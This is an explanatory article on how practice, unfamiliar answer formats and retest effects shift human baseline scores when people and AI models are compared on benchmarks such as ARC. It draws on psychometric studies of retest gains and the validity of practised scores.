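# Practice, format familiarity and learning effects in human baselines for AI

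## What must people learn before a new kind of test measures their ability?

Researchers who test an AI model on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, often give the same problems to a group of people. The group's score is the human baseline to which the model is compared. Many of these people have never seen the test before, so they have to learn how to enter an answer, what a complete answer looks like and what sort of problem they are facing. They do part of this learning while their mistakes count. The model may have trained on thousands of similar problems. How much this difference in preparation skews the comparison depends on what the newcomers lack.

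People and models receive the same problem in very different forms in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI), a collection of grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes an ARC task as a few pairs of grids, typically three, and one further grid without a partner. Each square holds one of ten values, which people see as colours. A single hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test taker has to work out the rule and build the missing partner.

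In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave these puzzles to 1,729 online workers, usually five each. The answer grid started as three by three black squares. Workers had to set its height and width from drop-down menus, choose colours, and fill the squares one at a time or with copy, paste and flood-fill tools. Before the real puzzles began, animated instructions explained the controls, and workers had to solve a tutorial puzzle and pass a short quiz.

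Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models in the same comparison, had no editor to learn. It received each grid as text, in the form of a list of rows, each a list of numbers, and had to reply in the same format. Such lists are common in computer code, so the layout is familiar to a language model. Later models seem to have learned more than the layout. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the ARC competitions, sent tasks to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning still labelled 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. It very likely learned them from ARC material in its training data.

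A construct is the ability that a test is designed to measure. The term comes from mental testing, and *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint handbook of three American professional bodies (AERA, APA and NCME), uses it for any concept or characteristic that a test is meant to measure. The format is how a task is presented and how the test taker gives an answer. Chollet's construct is the ability to acquire new skills efficiently, and the coloured editor and the lists of numbers are two formats for testing it. A practice item is an unscored example that people work through before the scored items, such as the tutorial puzzle above. In ARC, a practice item is a whole extra task with its own rule. The pairs of grids inside an ARC task are part of the question, so they are not practice items.

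For models, the corresponding terms describe how many worked examples the prompt contains. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, distinguished zero-shot testing, where the prompt contains only an instruction, from one-shot testing, which adds one example, and few-shot testing, which typically adds 10 to 100. None of these changes the model's weights. The paper described zero-shot testing as sometimes "unfairly hard". For example, a person asked to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" cannot tell which columns to include. The paper concluded that one-shot testing, or sometimes zero-shot, seemed the fairest comparison with people, who often get one example when they take on a task. That comparison counts only examples in the prompt, and a model given none may still have seen the format many times in training. The paper left open whether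 a model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one it learned in training.

### Interface, answer format and puzzle type

A newcomer has three things to learn. One is the interface, meaning which button does what. On a puzzle whose answer is a five-by-five grid, a worker may see the rule at once but overlook the menus for height and width, and submit a three-by-three grid that scores nothing. On the harder half of the puzzles, LeGris and colleagues found the wrong height or width in 26.5% of people's incorrect answers, against about 10% and 8% for two AI systems, which did not use the menus. The interface cannot explain all of these errors. In many ARC tasks the size of the answer follows from the rule, so a person who has misread the rule will also pick the wrong size, and the submitted grid looks the same as if they had overlooked the menus.

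People must learn what counts as a complete answer. ARC gives credit only for a grid that is right in every square. Someone who has found the right rule still fails if they draw the new shape but leave the rest black, assuming they don't need to copy the unchanged part. About one in ten of the workers' incorrect answers was a copy of a grid already on the screen, usually the test input and sometimes an example output. Some of these workers probably misunderstood what they had to produce. Others may have wanted to move on, since a third wrong answer brought up the next puzzle.

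People must also learn what kinds of rule the puzzles use. Someone who has done twenty ARC tasks knows to look for symmetry, counting, and shapes that move until they hit something. LeGris and colleagues noticed that people tend to struggle with rules that lay one section of the grid over another and combine the two by a logical operation. A newcomer may not think of such a rule, and may instead find another pattern that roughly fits the examples and submit a complete grid of the right size that follows the wrong rule.

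### When the learning is noise and when it is the ability

Mistakes with the interface or the answer format, such as missing a drop-down menu, usually don't reflect the ability a reasoning test is meant to measure. They still lower scores, more for some people than for others. Teaching people the controls and showing them a finished answer removes these mistakes without making the test a worse measure of reasoning.

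In some tests, handling the controls is part of the skill being measured. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) is a set of web and game tasks that keep moving while the player acts. In its human study, people could read the rules and controls for as long as they liked but did not see the task until the clock started. Their first few seconds of fumbling are noise unless the benchmark should measure how quickly players adjust to new controls.

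Chollet and colleagues write that it should not be possible to prepare for any ARC task in advance, because every task follows a different logic that the test taker has to discover. On that view, the ability being tested is working out what kind of rule applies. A person who has practised on two hundred tasks recognises some rules that a newcomer would have to discover, so their score rises but becomes a weaker measure of how they deal with novelty. The same practice would be fine before a school algebra test, since the course is meant to teach the standard types of equation.

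Even within ARC, the line between learning the format and learning the material is not perfectly sharp. Its designers publish 400 training tasks both to show the format and to expose test takers to what they call Core Knowledge, a small set of concepts, such as objects, basic topology and simple arithmetic, that people acquire in early childhood. A worker who solves the tutorial puzzle learns where the menus are and sees a complete answer, but also sees one example of an ARC rule.

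Psychologists who test animals make a similar distinction. They first make sure that a rat can move around the apparatus and tell shapes apart, and that it wants the food. Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Animal-AI Environment* that the psychologists are then usually interested in what the animal does on its first encounter with a particular type of maze, and that they count training on similar mazes as a confound. Beyret and colleagues applied this approach to AI agents by providing a simulated playground where an agent could learn to steer and push objects, while keeping the actual tests secret.

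They also showed that familiarity with one maze type can raise a score. They trained two agents with the same algorithm, one on random two-by-two mazes and the other in arenas with no maze-like structure, only increasing numbers of randomly placed walls. On two-by-two mazes, the first agent succeeded 99% of the time and the second 64%. On circular mazes, which neither had trained on, they succeeded 41% and 39% of the time. The two-by-two result alone would have made the maze-trained agent look like a far better navigator. People carry more over from one problem to the next than these small networks did, so the effect may not be the same size in people, but a high score on a familiar puzzle type may still reflect that familiarity.

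### Remembering, retrying and taking longer

Scores can also rise for reasons other than learning the format. For example, a person who sees the same puzzle twice may remember its answer. Remembering the answer helps only on that puzzle, whereas learning to resize the grid helps on every puzzle where size matters. Testers can separate the two effects with an alternate form, a fresh set of items of the same kind and difficulty, because remembered answers are useless there. According to ARC Prize, keeping the scored puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising them, but a model trained on many public puzzles can still benefit if the secret ones closely resemble them. ARC Prize believes this has happened with the first two versions of its benchmark.

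Scores can also rise when people get repeated attempts at the same item. In the study by LeGris and colleagues, workers were told when a grid they submitted was wrong and had up to three attempts at each puzzle. On the harder half of the puzzles, average accuracy was 47.8% after one attempt, 60.2% after two and 64.2% after three. People had ruled out a wrong answer between attempts but had not practised on other puzzles. Some of the gain may also come from correcting slips with the controls rather than from better reasoning. The paper labels the three figures "1-shot", "2-shot" and "3-shot", which can be confusing because the GPT-3 paper uses "shot" to mean a worked example, not an attempt. A second attempt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy only from 19.3% to 20.7%, so allowing two attempts favoured people over that model.

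More time can raise scores without any learning. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about images and varied how long each image stayed on the screen. Accuracy was 8.8 percentage points higher when people could look for as long as they wanted than when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds. Each image appeared in every viewing condition, but to different participants, so practice cannot explain the difference. If a study gives people both a practice round and a longer time limit, researchers cannot tell which of the two helped.

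### Two opposite errors

When people are unfamiliar with a test's format, a model looks too strong in comparison. Suppose people find the right rule in 80% of puzzles but fail one in ten of those because they use the wrong grid size or leave the answer unfinished, so they score 72%. A model that solves 76% of the puzzles and makes no format errors then appears to beat people, although it finds the rule less often than they do.

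Researchers make the opposite error when they compare people who have practiced at length to a model given only a bare instruction. If the model also finds the rule in 80% of puzzles but writes a quarter of those answers in a form that the scoring program rejects, it scores 60%, and part of its apparent weakness is a misunderstanding about notation. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites a similar finding by Hu and Frank, that a task's auxiliary demands can hide what a model can do. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, warn of both errors. They argue that a task that relies on people's fallible memory can make their scores artificially low, while past experience can inflate human scores and make the machine seem far worse than it is. They also note that some studies do not report how expert their human participants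 were, so readers cannot tell whether the comparison favors the people or the machine.

When human and model scores are close, a modest shift in the human baseline is enough to change which is higher. In the image study by Kang and colleagues, 13 of 20 models scored above people who had only glimpsed the picture. On the same questions, only 6 of those models scored above people who had read the question first and looked for as long as they wanted. This difference came from viewing conditions, but a practice effect of similar size would change the comparison just as much.

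In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguished between a system's performance on a given test and its competence, meaning what it is able to do. In one of his examples, image-recognition networks label a swirl of grey bars "crossword puzzle". The label looks absurd because the network can answer only from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict, so what had looked like a difference in vision came from the restricted answer format.

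People and models need not get identical preparation. Firestone points out that researchers studying reward give rats water and children stickers, because the same reward for both would not test the same thing. The same applies to formats. A tour of the drop-down menus is useless to a model that answers in text, and a note on how to write nested lists would do little for a person who answers with a mouse.

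## How much do scores rise when people retake a test?

The retest effect is the rise in scores when people take the same or an equivalent test again. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) cites estimates that as many as 25% to 50% of applicants for jobs and places in education take the same ability test more than once. Employers and clinicians want to know how much of a second score comes from having seen the test before, and psychologists have run well over a hundred studies to find out. For an AI benchmark, the retest effect gives a rough idea of how much higher the human baseline would be if the people had already taken a test of that kind.

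### How researchers measure the gain

In the simplest study, a group of people takes a test, waits for some days or months without any teaching, and takes it again. The researchers subtract the first average from the second and divide by the standard deviation (SD) of the first scores, the usual measure of how widely people's scores spread:

gain in SDs = (average at second sitting − average at first sitting) ÷ SD at first sitting

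Dividing a score gain by the test's standard deviation (SD) puts gains on different tests, such as a 13-item puzzle test and a long vocabulary test, on one scale. On many tests, about two thirds of people score within one SD of the average. IQ scores have an SD of 15 points, so the 4.5-point gain that Breit, Scherrer and Preckel (2022) expect from retesting alone within a year is 0.3 SD.

Other things can change between the two sittings, and a comparison group helps separate their effects from those of practice. Racine, Gou and colleagues (2018), in *Correction for retest effects across repeated measures of cognitive functioning*, tested 560 older patients before major surgery and several times in the 18 months after it. They gave the same tests to 118 similar people who had no operation. The patients' raw scores seemed to hold steady or improve after surgery. When the researchers subtracted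 the comparison group's average gain, they found a sharp fall soon after the operation that practice had hidden, followed by a recovery.

Gains can also look too large if only people with poor first scores retake the test. In *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try Again*, Schleicher, Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2010) studied 7,031 applicants to a US government agency who had failed its written tests and retook them a year later. Some had probably just had a bad day, so the group would have scored somewhat higher the second time even if they had learned nothing.

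### The average gain

Four meta-analyses, which each pool the results of many studies, found average gains of 0.23 to 0.42 standard deviations from the first test to the second. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* (Scharfen, Blum and Holling, 2018) lists the four, the earliest by Kulik, Kulik and Bangert in 1984.

Hausknecht and colleagues pooled 50 studies, with 107 samples and 134,436 people, and found an average gain of 0.26 SD after correcting for sampling and measurement error. Scharfen, Jansen and Holling (2018), in *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests*, quote a slightly lower figure from the same work, 0.24 SD across 75 samples. They pooled 68 studies of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and found a gain of 0.28 SD.

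*Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) is a broader meta-analysis of 786 test results from 174 samples in 122 studies, covering up to four sittings. *Polygenic scores for executive functioning as predictors of performance improvements*, a later paper on retesting in psychiatric patients, gives the meta-analysis's average gains as 0.3 SD from the first sitting to the second and 0.5 SD from the first to the third.

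These averages mix people who saw the same items again with people who got an alternate form. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) reports that, across several meta-analyses, the average gain was 0.37 to 0.42 SD on identical forms and 0.22 to 0.23 SD on alternate forms.

Single studies can find much larger gains. Jendryczko, Scharfen and Holling (2019), in *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*, gave a puzzle test seven times, three to four days apart, to participants who were mostly students in Germany. Each puzzle was a four-by-four grid of symbols, and participants chose the missing cell from 16 options. Every sitting used 13 new puzzles of matched difficulty. Before the first sitting, the researchers explained each rule that the puzzles could follow, set an exercise on it, and turned away anyone who failed an exercise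 three times. The remaining participants still gained 0.72 SD at the second sitting, even though they knew the rules and the format before the first.

That figure needs some care because Jendryczko and colleagues measured it on a scale of estimated ability, from which their statistical model had removed measurement error. Raw scores rose from 7.7 correct answers at the first sitting to a peak of 9.9 at the fourth. This gain of about 0.73 SD covers three retests, so the raw gain at the second sitting alone was smaller. People also learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right, which is feedback most ability tests don't give.

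*Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Pallentin, Rummel and Danner, 2026) also found a large effect. Its 203 participants gained about 10 IQ points, or two thirds of an SD, at each of two retests. The meta-analytic average of a quarter to a third of an SD is a reasonable starting guess for an unstudied test, but the gain on a particular test can differ from it by a factor of two or more.

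### Why a new set of items may not remove the gain

Sommer and Arendasy report that when an alternate form differs from the original only on the surface, people often gain almost as much as they do on an identical form. The difference of about 0.2 SD between identical and alternate forms may therefore reflect more than remembered answers.

Test designers call the features of an item that determine its difficulty "radicals" and the surface features that don't affect its difficulty "incidentals". In a puzzle where a triangle turns ninety degrees from one cell to the next and the number of dots beside it grows by one, the turning and counting are the radicals. Replacing the triangle with an arrow and the dots with crosses makes the puzzle look new, but a person solves it by the same steps.

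On this account, people mainly learn from the first sitting which features to check and in what order, and they can use this method on any item built from the same rules. An alternate form that combines the rules differently, or uses other rules, gives them fewer chances to use it. The lower average for alternate forms therefore reflects changes in design as well as the loss of remembered answers. In a grid-puzzle benchmark, recolouring a puzzle would stop people from copying a remembered answer but leave most of their other advantages in place.

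Gains from practice can disappear when a test changes, if people had learned a surface detail. In the Symbol Digit Modalities Test, people convert a long row of symbols into digits as fast as possible, using a key that pairs each symbol with a digit. *Plateau of practice effects and noise with repeat SDMT testing* describes an earlier study in which patients with multiple sclerosis took this test every month. Their scores rose by 1.2 points per test in the first six months and by 0.4 points per test after that. When the testers switched to a new key after two years, scores fell back to where they had started. The patients had apparently learned the old pairings, which didn't help with the new key.

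### How long the gains continue, and how long they last

Scores usually rise most between the first and second sittings. In the broad meta-analysis by Scharfen and colleagues, they levelled off after the third. Hausknecht's data, which Schleicher and colleagues convert to percentiles, do not show the same slowing. An applicant at the 50th percentile on the first test would reach the 60th on the second and the 71st on the third. The 71st percentile is about 0.55 SD above the average, so the second gain was at least as large as the first. In a field study of 4,726 candidates for law enforcement jobs who retook identical tests, scores rose at both the second and the third sitting (Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr, 2002, *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting*).

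In other studies, scores plateaued later or did not plateau during the study. Working-memory scores rose up to the fourth sitting, as did scores on the grid puzzles that Jendryczko and colleagues gave seven times. *Polygenic scores for executive functioning* reports steady gains across four visits over 18 months. In the multiple sclerosis study with monthly symbol tests, patients improved until they had repeated the test 18 times. Jendryczko and colleagues point out that the meta-analyses include few studies with more than three sittings. "About the third sitting" is a fair description of where the average curve levels off, but the evidence for it is thin, and it is not a limit on what people can learn.

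Gains from retaking a test fade slowly. Salthouse, Schroeder and Ferrer (2004), in *Estimating retest effects in longitudinal assessments of cognitive functioning in adults*, estimated that the benefit of an earlier test remained detectable for at least seven years in adults aged 18 to 60. Other estimates run from about two to thirteen years. Elman, Buchholz and colleagues (2025), in *Practice effects persist over two decades of cognitive testing*, report effects over a still longer period in people who took tests repeatedly.

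When people retake a test years later, ageing can lower their scores while practice raises them. One way to separate the two effects is to compare people taking the test a second time with people of the same age taking it for the first time. This comparison needs to adjust for dropout, because people who return tend to differ from those who don't.

### What makes the gain larger or smaller

Pallentin and colleagues found that scores rose most on memory tasks and least on tests of creativity. A 2012 meta-analysis by Calamia, Markon and Tranel looked at tests that clinicians use to assess brain function and found average gains between 0.16 and 0.34 SD, depending on the ability. A longer gap between sittings usually makes the gain smaller.

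Gains also vary with age and other personal characteristics, although the evidence is less consistent. In Schleicher and colleagues' study of job applicants, people under 40 improved more than older people, and women improved more than men. White applicants improved more than Black or Hispanic applicants on several of the tests, and this difference was larger on written tests than on interviews and group exercises.

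Researchers disagree about whether people with higher initial ability gain more from retaking a test. Kulik and colleagues found in 1984 that low, medium and high scorers gained 0.17, 0.40 and 0.80 SD respectively. Sommer and Arendasy suggest that able people may gain more because they find more of the items easy, which leaves them attention to improve their method. But Pallentin and colleagues found that people improved at much the same rate whatever their starting level.

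*Quantification of practice effects in a self-administered online cognitive pre-screening test* found the opposite pattern. People whom an algorithm had classed as cognitively impaired got up to four more items right on the logical tasks when they retook the test, while the others' scores hardly changed. The stronger group may have had little room to improve. The disagreement matters for benchmarks that compare a model to the best human performers, because practice would raise that standard more than the average if able people gain most.

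Instruction adds to the gain. Sommer and Arendasy distinguish three kinds of preparation:

- Familiarisation, which only shows people how the test works, has a negligible effect on scores.
- Practice on sample items, with or without feedback, raises scores by 0.22 to 0.40 SD.
- Coaching, in which an instructor adds teaching, feedback and advice on strategy to practice, raises them by 0.33 to 0.64 SD.

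Coaching seems to help mostly through the practice it includes, since the teaching adds only a little. The negligible effect of familiarisation is more surprising, given how much trouble an unfamiliar grid editor can cause. Familiarisation probably adds so little because most people who take a standard ability test already know how to mark an answer.

### People also get faster

People can improve by answering questions faster, without getting more of them right. Scharfen, Blum and Holling studied this in tests of mental speed, where most items are easy and the main measure is how long people take. They pooled 36 studies with 21,810 participants. One study supplied 19,330 of them, but excluding it hardly changed the results.

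Compared with the first sitting, response times were 0.24 SD lower at the second, 0.37 SD lower at the third and 0.50 SD lower at the fourth. The third and fourth sittings each added about 0.13 SD, so there was no sign of a plateau by then. Each extra year between the first two sittings reduced the benefit by only about 0.05 SD. Age made almost no difference among participants aged 12 to 70.

The kind of task made more difference. In simple tasks, such as pressing a key when a signal appears, people gained little after the second sitting. They kept improving in complex tasks, which required them to compare or order things or hold back a response, and their response times had fallen by 0.27 SD at the second sitting and 0.43 SD at the third. Nearly all the studies used the same form at each sitting, so Scharfen and colleagues could not test whether new items would have reduced the effect.

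When a benchmark has a strict time limit, gains in speed and accuracy both raise scores, because people who work faster reach more items. Without a time limit, some of the benefit of practice goes into speed, which doesn't show up when only scores are compared.

### What a quarter of an SD does to a comparison

Suppose first-timers average 60% on a benchmark, with an SD of 20 percentage points. A retest gain of 0.25 SD is 5 points, which would raise their average to 65% on the second sitting. If scores follow a bell curve, a person who started at the 50th percentile would move to about the 60th percentile of first-time scores.

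A model that scores 63% is 3 points above people's average on their first attempt and 2 points below the same people's average on their second. It would rank at about the 56th percentile of first-attempt scores and the 46th percentile of second-attempt scores. If people retook an identical form and gained 0.4 SD, their average would rise to 68%, 5 points above the model.

The spread of scores matters as much as the gain. If the SD were 10 points instead of 20, a gain of 0.25 SD would raise people only to 62.5%, and the model would stay just ahead. Readers cannot make this calculation if a study reports only the human average.

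Converting a retest gain from standard deviations (SDs) to points is also harder when each person attempts few items. In the ARC study by LeGris and colleagues, most workers attempted only five puzzles, so their scores depended partly on which puzzles they happened to get. This luck increases the SD, so multiplying that SD by a gain from a long, reliable test would overstate how many points people would gain.

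### Why the figures transfer only loosely to AI benchmarks

Most retest studies use familiar types of test. In Hausknecht and colleagues' meta-analysis, 84% of the studies took place in educational settings, where people are used to timed multiple-choice questions. Newcomers have more to learn on a benchmark with its own editor or an unusual kind of puzzle, so a second sitting could raise their scores by more than a quarter of an SD. The gain might be smaller on a benchmark of multiple-choice chemistry questions, because people who do not know the chemistry will still not know it the next day.

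People who retake a test have also had far more practice than the usual warm-up before a benchmark provides. They have worked through an entire test and then had days or months to think about it. Sommer and Arendasy suspect that some also practise on sample items in the meantime. One or two practice items just before the test would probably bring only part of that benefit, and how fast people improve within a single sitting is a separate question. But the students in Jendryczko and colleagues' study had already done an exercise on every rule and still improved markedly at the second sitting, so a human baseline may still need an allowance for practice even if people completed a tutorial.

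A job applicant who retakes a test has a strong reason to work out what went wrong the first time. An online worker paid a fixed fee for finishing has less reason to do so, and may gain less. Schleicher and colleagues cite a study of undergraduates by Reeve and Lam in which more motivated test takers generally improved more. Online workers may also have met similar puzzles in earlier paid studies. Because the benefits of practice can last for years, their first recorded scores may already include part of the gain.

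## Are practised scores more valid than first scores?

A test score is valid to the extent that it reflects what the test is meant to measure. When people score higher the second time, practice may have made their score more valid or less valid. Whether the first or second score makes the better human baseline therefore depends on why the score rose.

Jendryczko and colleagues describe three possible causes, a scheme they credit to Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007), in *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests*:

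- The ability itself may have grown, as a runner gets fitter by running. Each score was then accurate on the day.
- Something that held people back the first time, such as nerves or a misread instruction, may have gone. The second score is then more valid.
- People may have learned something that helps only on this test, such as ruling out wrong options without solving the problem. The first score is then more valid.

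These causes can act together. Suppose someone goes from 12 correct answers to 16, gaining two because they now understand the instructions and two because they remember the answers. The best estimate of their ability is 14, so the first score is too low and the later one is too high.

### Does the ability itself grow?

If practice improved general reasoning, people would also do better on tests they had never seen. Matton, Vautier and Raufaste (2011), in *Test-specificity of the advantage of retaking cognitive ability tests*, tested this prediction with applicants for airline pilot training in France. They compared at least 130 retakers with at least 500 first-timers in each of two selection rounds. In the first round, retakers scored higher on the tests they had taken before, but not on tests that were new to both groups. By the next round, the retakers had taken those new tests before,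 and they scored higher on them too.

The retakers had presumably failed to win a place the first time. If they were slightly weaker than the first-timers, equal scores on the new tests could reflect a small general improvement. But other studies also suggest that gains from practice don't carry over to new tests. *Practice-Oriented Retest Learning as the Basic Form of Cognitive Plasticity* (Yang, 2011) describes a large study of people aged 18 to 60 who practised reasoning, memory and planning tasks online for six weeks. They improved on those tasks but not on other tests of the same abilities. Results for working memory and control of attention are more mixed, and some studies find improvement on untrained tasks.

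Sommer and Arendasy conclude from a wider set of studies that the gains stay within narrow abilities. A person who gets better at completing letter series has acquired a real skill, but probably hasn't become better at reasoning in general. A higher score at a second sitting is therefore unlikely to reflect growth in general ability.

### How much of the gain comes from calmer test takers?

Anxious people tend to score lower on ability tests. Worry may use up attention that they need for the problems, so their scores understate their ability. Or they may worry because they know they are weak at such problems, in which case their scores are accurate.

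Jendryczko and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in their study of students who took a puzzle test seven times. At each sitting, the students first rated five statements about fear of failure. Their average fear score fell from 16.6 at the first sitting to 11.9 at the last, on a scale from 5 to 35. The researchers fitted a statistical model in which both ability and fear could affect the chance of solving each puzzle. If fear lowered that chance among equally able students, it was distorting the scores.

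At the first sitting, fear had this effect on six of the 13 puzzles. It affected four at the second sitting, two at the third, and one or two at each later one. Most of the affected puzzles were of medium difficulty. This makes sense because a worried student can still solve an easy puzzle and would have failed a very hard one anyway. When the researchers tested all 13 puzzles together, they found a distortion only at the first two sittings, with weaker evidence for the second. Once they had allowed for this distortion, weaker students were no more anxious than stronger ones.

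The distortion shrank most between the first and second sittings, when scores also rose most. But scores kept rising until the fourth sitting, after the distortion had gone, so reduced anxiety cannot explain the whole rise. The researchers also did not manipulate anxiety. Students may have become calmer because they understood the task better, and that understanding may also have raised their scores.

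Other findings also give reason to doubt that anxiety matters much. Jendryczko and colleagues note that Sommer and Arendasy found no such distortion in three studies. Familiarisation also hardly changes scores, even though Sommer and Arendasy report that it makes people less anxious. However, the students in the seven-sitting study faced no consequences for doing badly, and anxiety may have a larger effect when a job is at stake.

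### Eye movements during practice

Fehringer (2023), in *Different Perspectives on Retest Effects in the Context of Spatial Thinking*, looked for signs of both growing familiarity and better methods. He recorded the eye movements of 141 students as they solved puzzles about Rubik's cubes. Each puzzle showed a solved cube on the left and a cube with one or two twisted parts on the right. The students decided whether undoing the twists would produce the cube on the left. Each of the six difficulty levels had four trial puzzles followed by 48 scored ones. Puzzles in the same level called for the same method but looked different, so remembering an answer didn't help.

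Students became faster and more accurate within the levels, and they learned to adjust where they looked to suit the puzzles. In the two easiest levels, the twisted cube showed nearly everything they needed, and they spent less and less time looking at the solved one. In the two medium levels, the solved cube was more useful, and they looked at it more as they went on.

Other measurements suggested that students were growing familiar with the task. Fehringer used changes in pupil size to estimate mental effort, which fell during the two easiest levels and again during the fifth, which introduced a new kind of twist. Confidence clearly rose only during about the first half of the first level. Four trial puzzles were evidently not enough for students to get used to the task.

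Fehringer expected students' eye movements to become more systematic and more alike from one puzzle to the next, but mostly they did not. Faster answers are hard to interpret, because some weaker students seem to have given up on the hardest puzzles and guessed. The study suggests that people both get used to a task and find better methods within one sitting, but it does not show how much each contributes to the gain.

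### Remembered answers and better methods

People who retake a test may also remember its items. In *Implications of Short-Term Retest Effects for the Interpretation of Longitudinal Change*, Salthouse and Tucker-Drob (2008) gave adults aged 18 to over 80 a set of 16 tests twice, usually about a week apart. The second time, 227 people got identical items and 205 got new ones. Scores on memory and reasoning tests generally rose more with identical items, while scores on most speed and spatial tests rose about as much with new items. Vocabulary scores hardly changed in either group.

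The reasoning gains on new items were small in that study, but they can build up over more sittings. In an experiment Yang describes, 31 older adults practised reasoning, speed and attention tests in eight sessions, with new items each time. They solved more items on all three kinds of test, but the share of attempted items they got right rose only in reasoning, which suggests that they found better methods as well as working faster. They still improved at reasoning after the researchers allowed for anxiety.

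Sommer and Arendasy also attribute retest gains to better methods. They argue that people refine their methods mainly on items they find easy, such as those they have at least a 70% chance of solving. An adaptive test picks items that each person has about an even chance of solving, so it offers less opportunity for this learning. Sommer and Arendasy report that people who start with an adaptive test do gain less when retested.

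The strongest evidence against trusting second scores comes from Lievens and colleagues, who studied 941 candidates who took a high-stakes ability test. They found no bias in the first scores. The second scores reflected general ability less and memory more, and they no longer predicted the outcome the test was meant to predict.

Sommer and Arendasy cite several studies in which scores were related to general ability in much the same way after retesting as before. Remembered items may explain some of the disagreement with Lievens and colleagues, because, as Sommer and Arendasy note, a test can become more closely tied to long-term memory when items leak and people memorise them. The result from Lievens and colleagues is a good reason to be wary of second scores in general, but it doesn't show that every kind of practice makes a test less valid.

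### Teaching people the rules of matrix puzzles

A matrix puzzle is a grid of figures with one missing, which the test taker has to infer from the rows and columns. In one example, the first row shows a circle, a cross, and a circle with a cross inside it. The second row shows a square, a dot, and a square with a dot inside it. The third figure in each row combines the first two, so if the third row starts with a triangle and a star, the missing figure is a triangle with a star inside it.

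Psychologists use matrix puzzles to measure fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems without relying on stored knowledge. A newcomer has to think of the rule, while someone who has learned that these puzzles often combine two figures only has to check whether this one does.

In Jendryczko and colleagues' study, students learned all six possible rules of the matrix puzzles before the first test. Teaching the rules has a clear advantage because it leaves each puzzle with only one right answer. Otherwise, a clever person can sometimes find a pattern that the designer never thought of and choose a different answer for a good reason.

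The disadvantage is that the puzzles may no longer measure the same thing. Jendryczko and colleagues doubt how well their test measures fluid reasoning. They cite the psychologist Raymond Cattell, who held that people taking such a test must not be able to recall answers from memory. The students in the study still had to work out which rules a puzzle followed, keep several in mind at once and deduce the missing figure. That takes reasoning, but probably relies more on working memory and less on discovery than an ordinary matrix test does.

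The study had no untaught group, so it does not show how much the teaching raised scores. Yang describes an experiment that did compare teaching with practice, in which Baltes and colleagues randomly assigned 72 older adults to three groups. One group had five sessions with a tutor, who taught strategies for two tests about relations between figures and gave feedback. Another practised the same tests for five sessions without instruction or feedback, and the third had neither tutoring nor practice.

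The tutored and self-taught groups both improved more than the third group on other tests, and by similar amounts, mainly on puzzles much like the ones they had practised. People can evidently work out useful strategies without a teacher, so withholding the rules won't keep a test new for people who do enough puzzles.

Whether a score still measures reasoning after people are taught the rules depends on which kind of reasoning the researcher wants to measure. The score can show how well people apply known rules to new figures, but it is a poor measure of how well they discover rules, which is what ARC's designers want to test.

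### Which formats respond most to practice?

In *Practice Effects with Traditional Mental Test Items* (1980), Wing compared several kinds of question in an exam for US government jobs, using data from 66,303 people. The exam had five scored parts of 30 questions each and an unscored sixth part. For some randomly chosen applicants, the sixth part was another version of one of the five, so Wing could compare scores on the same version when applicants took it first and when they took it second.

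Practice on one part of the test raised scores by one or two questions out of 30 on letter series, geometric analogies, deductions from tables and statements, and arithmetic. The gains were smallest on vocabulary, reading and questions that drew on general knowledge. Wing concluded that practice helps most when items follow specific rules. If so, practice should substantially raise scores on matrix and ARC puzzles, since designers build both from rules.

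The Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), a test for admission to graduate study in the US, gave a more dramatic example. In October 1977, its designers added a section on analytical ability. Powers and Swinton (1981), in *Extending the Measurement of Graduate Admission Abilities Beyond the Verbal and Quantitative*, list three main question types:

- "Analysis of explanations" used a short story and had complicated directions.
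- "Logical diagrams" asked how categories relate to one another.
- "Analytical reasoning" asked for conclusions from a set of stated relationships.

A year later, the testers noticed that the analytical questions were harder in the real exam than they had been in trials. In the trials, the questions had come in the last section, after candidates had answered others of the same type. In *Investigation of Practice Effects on Item Types in the Graduate Record Examinations* (1983), Swinton, Wild and Wallmark tested whether this practice had made the questions easier. They gave the same set of questions early in the exam to some randomly chosen groups and at the end to others, with about 1,400 people in each group.

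On the GRE's analysis of explanations questions, people who answered a set at the end got about one to four more questions right out of 40, depending on the version. That is a large effect for 25 minutes of earlier practice with no teaching. Scores on logical diagrams also rose. In a later study, the researchers found no clear benefit from practice on verbal and mathematical questions. The GRE dropped both analysis of explanations and logical diagrams in autumn 1981.

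Self-study had a similar effect. Powers and Swinton (1984), in *Effects of self-study for coachable test item types*, sent preparation materials to randomly chosen candidates. After about four hours of study, their analytical scores were about 53 points higher than those of other candidates, on a scale from 200 to 800. The improvement came from the same two question types, while scores on analytical reasoning questions hardly improved.

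Powers (1986), in *Relationships of Test Item Characteristics to Test Preparation/Test Practice Effects*, then brought together ten studies that reported effects for separate question types. Gains from practice and preparation were strongly related to question format and to the length and complexity of the directions. Ten studies is a small number, and questions with long directions may differ from others in other ways. But the finding fits the GRE results, and it suggests that practice helps people most on benchmarks with an unusual interface or complicated instructions.

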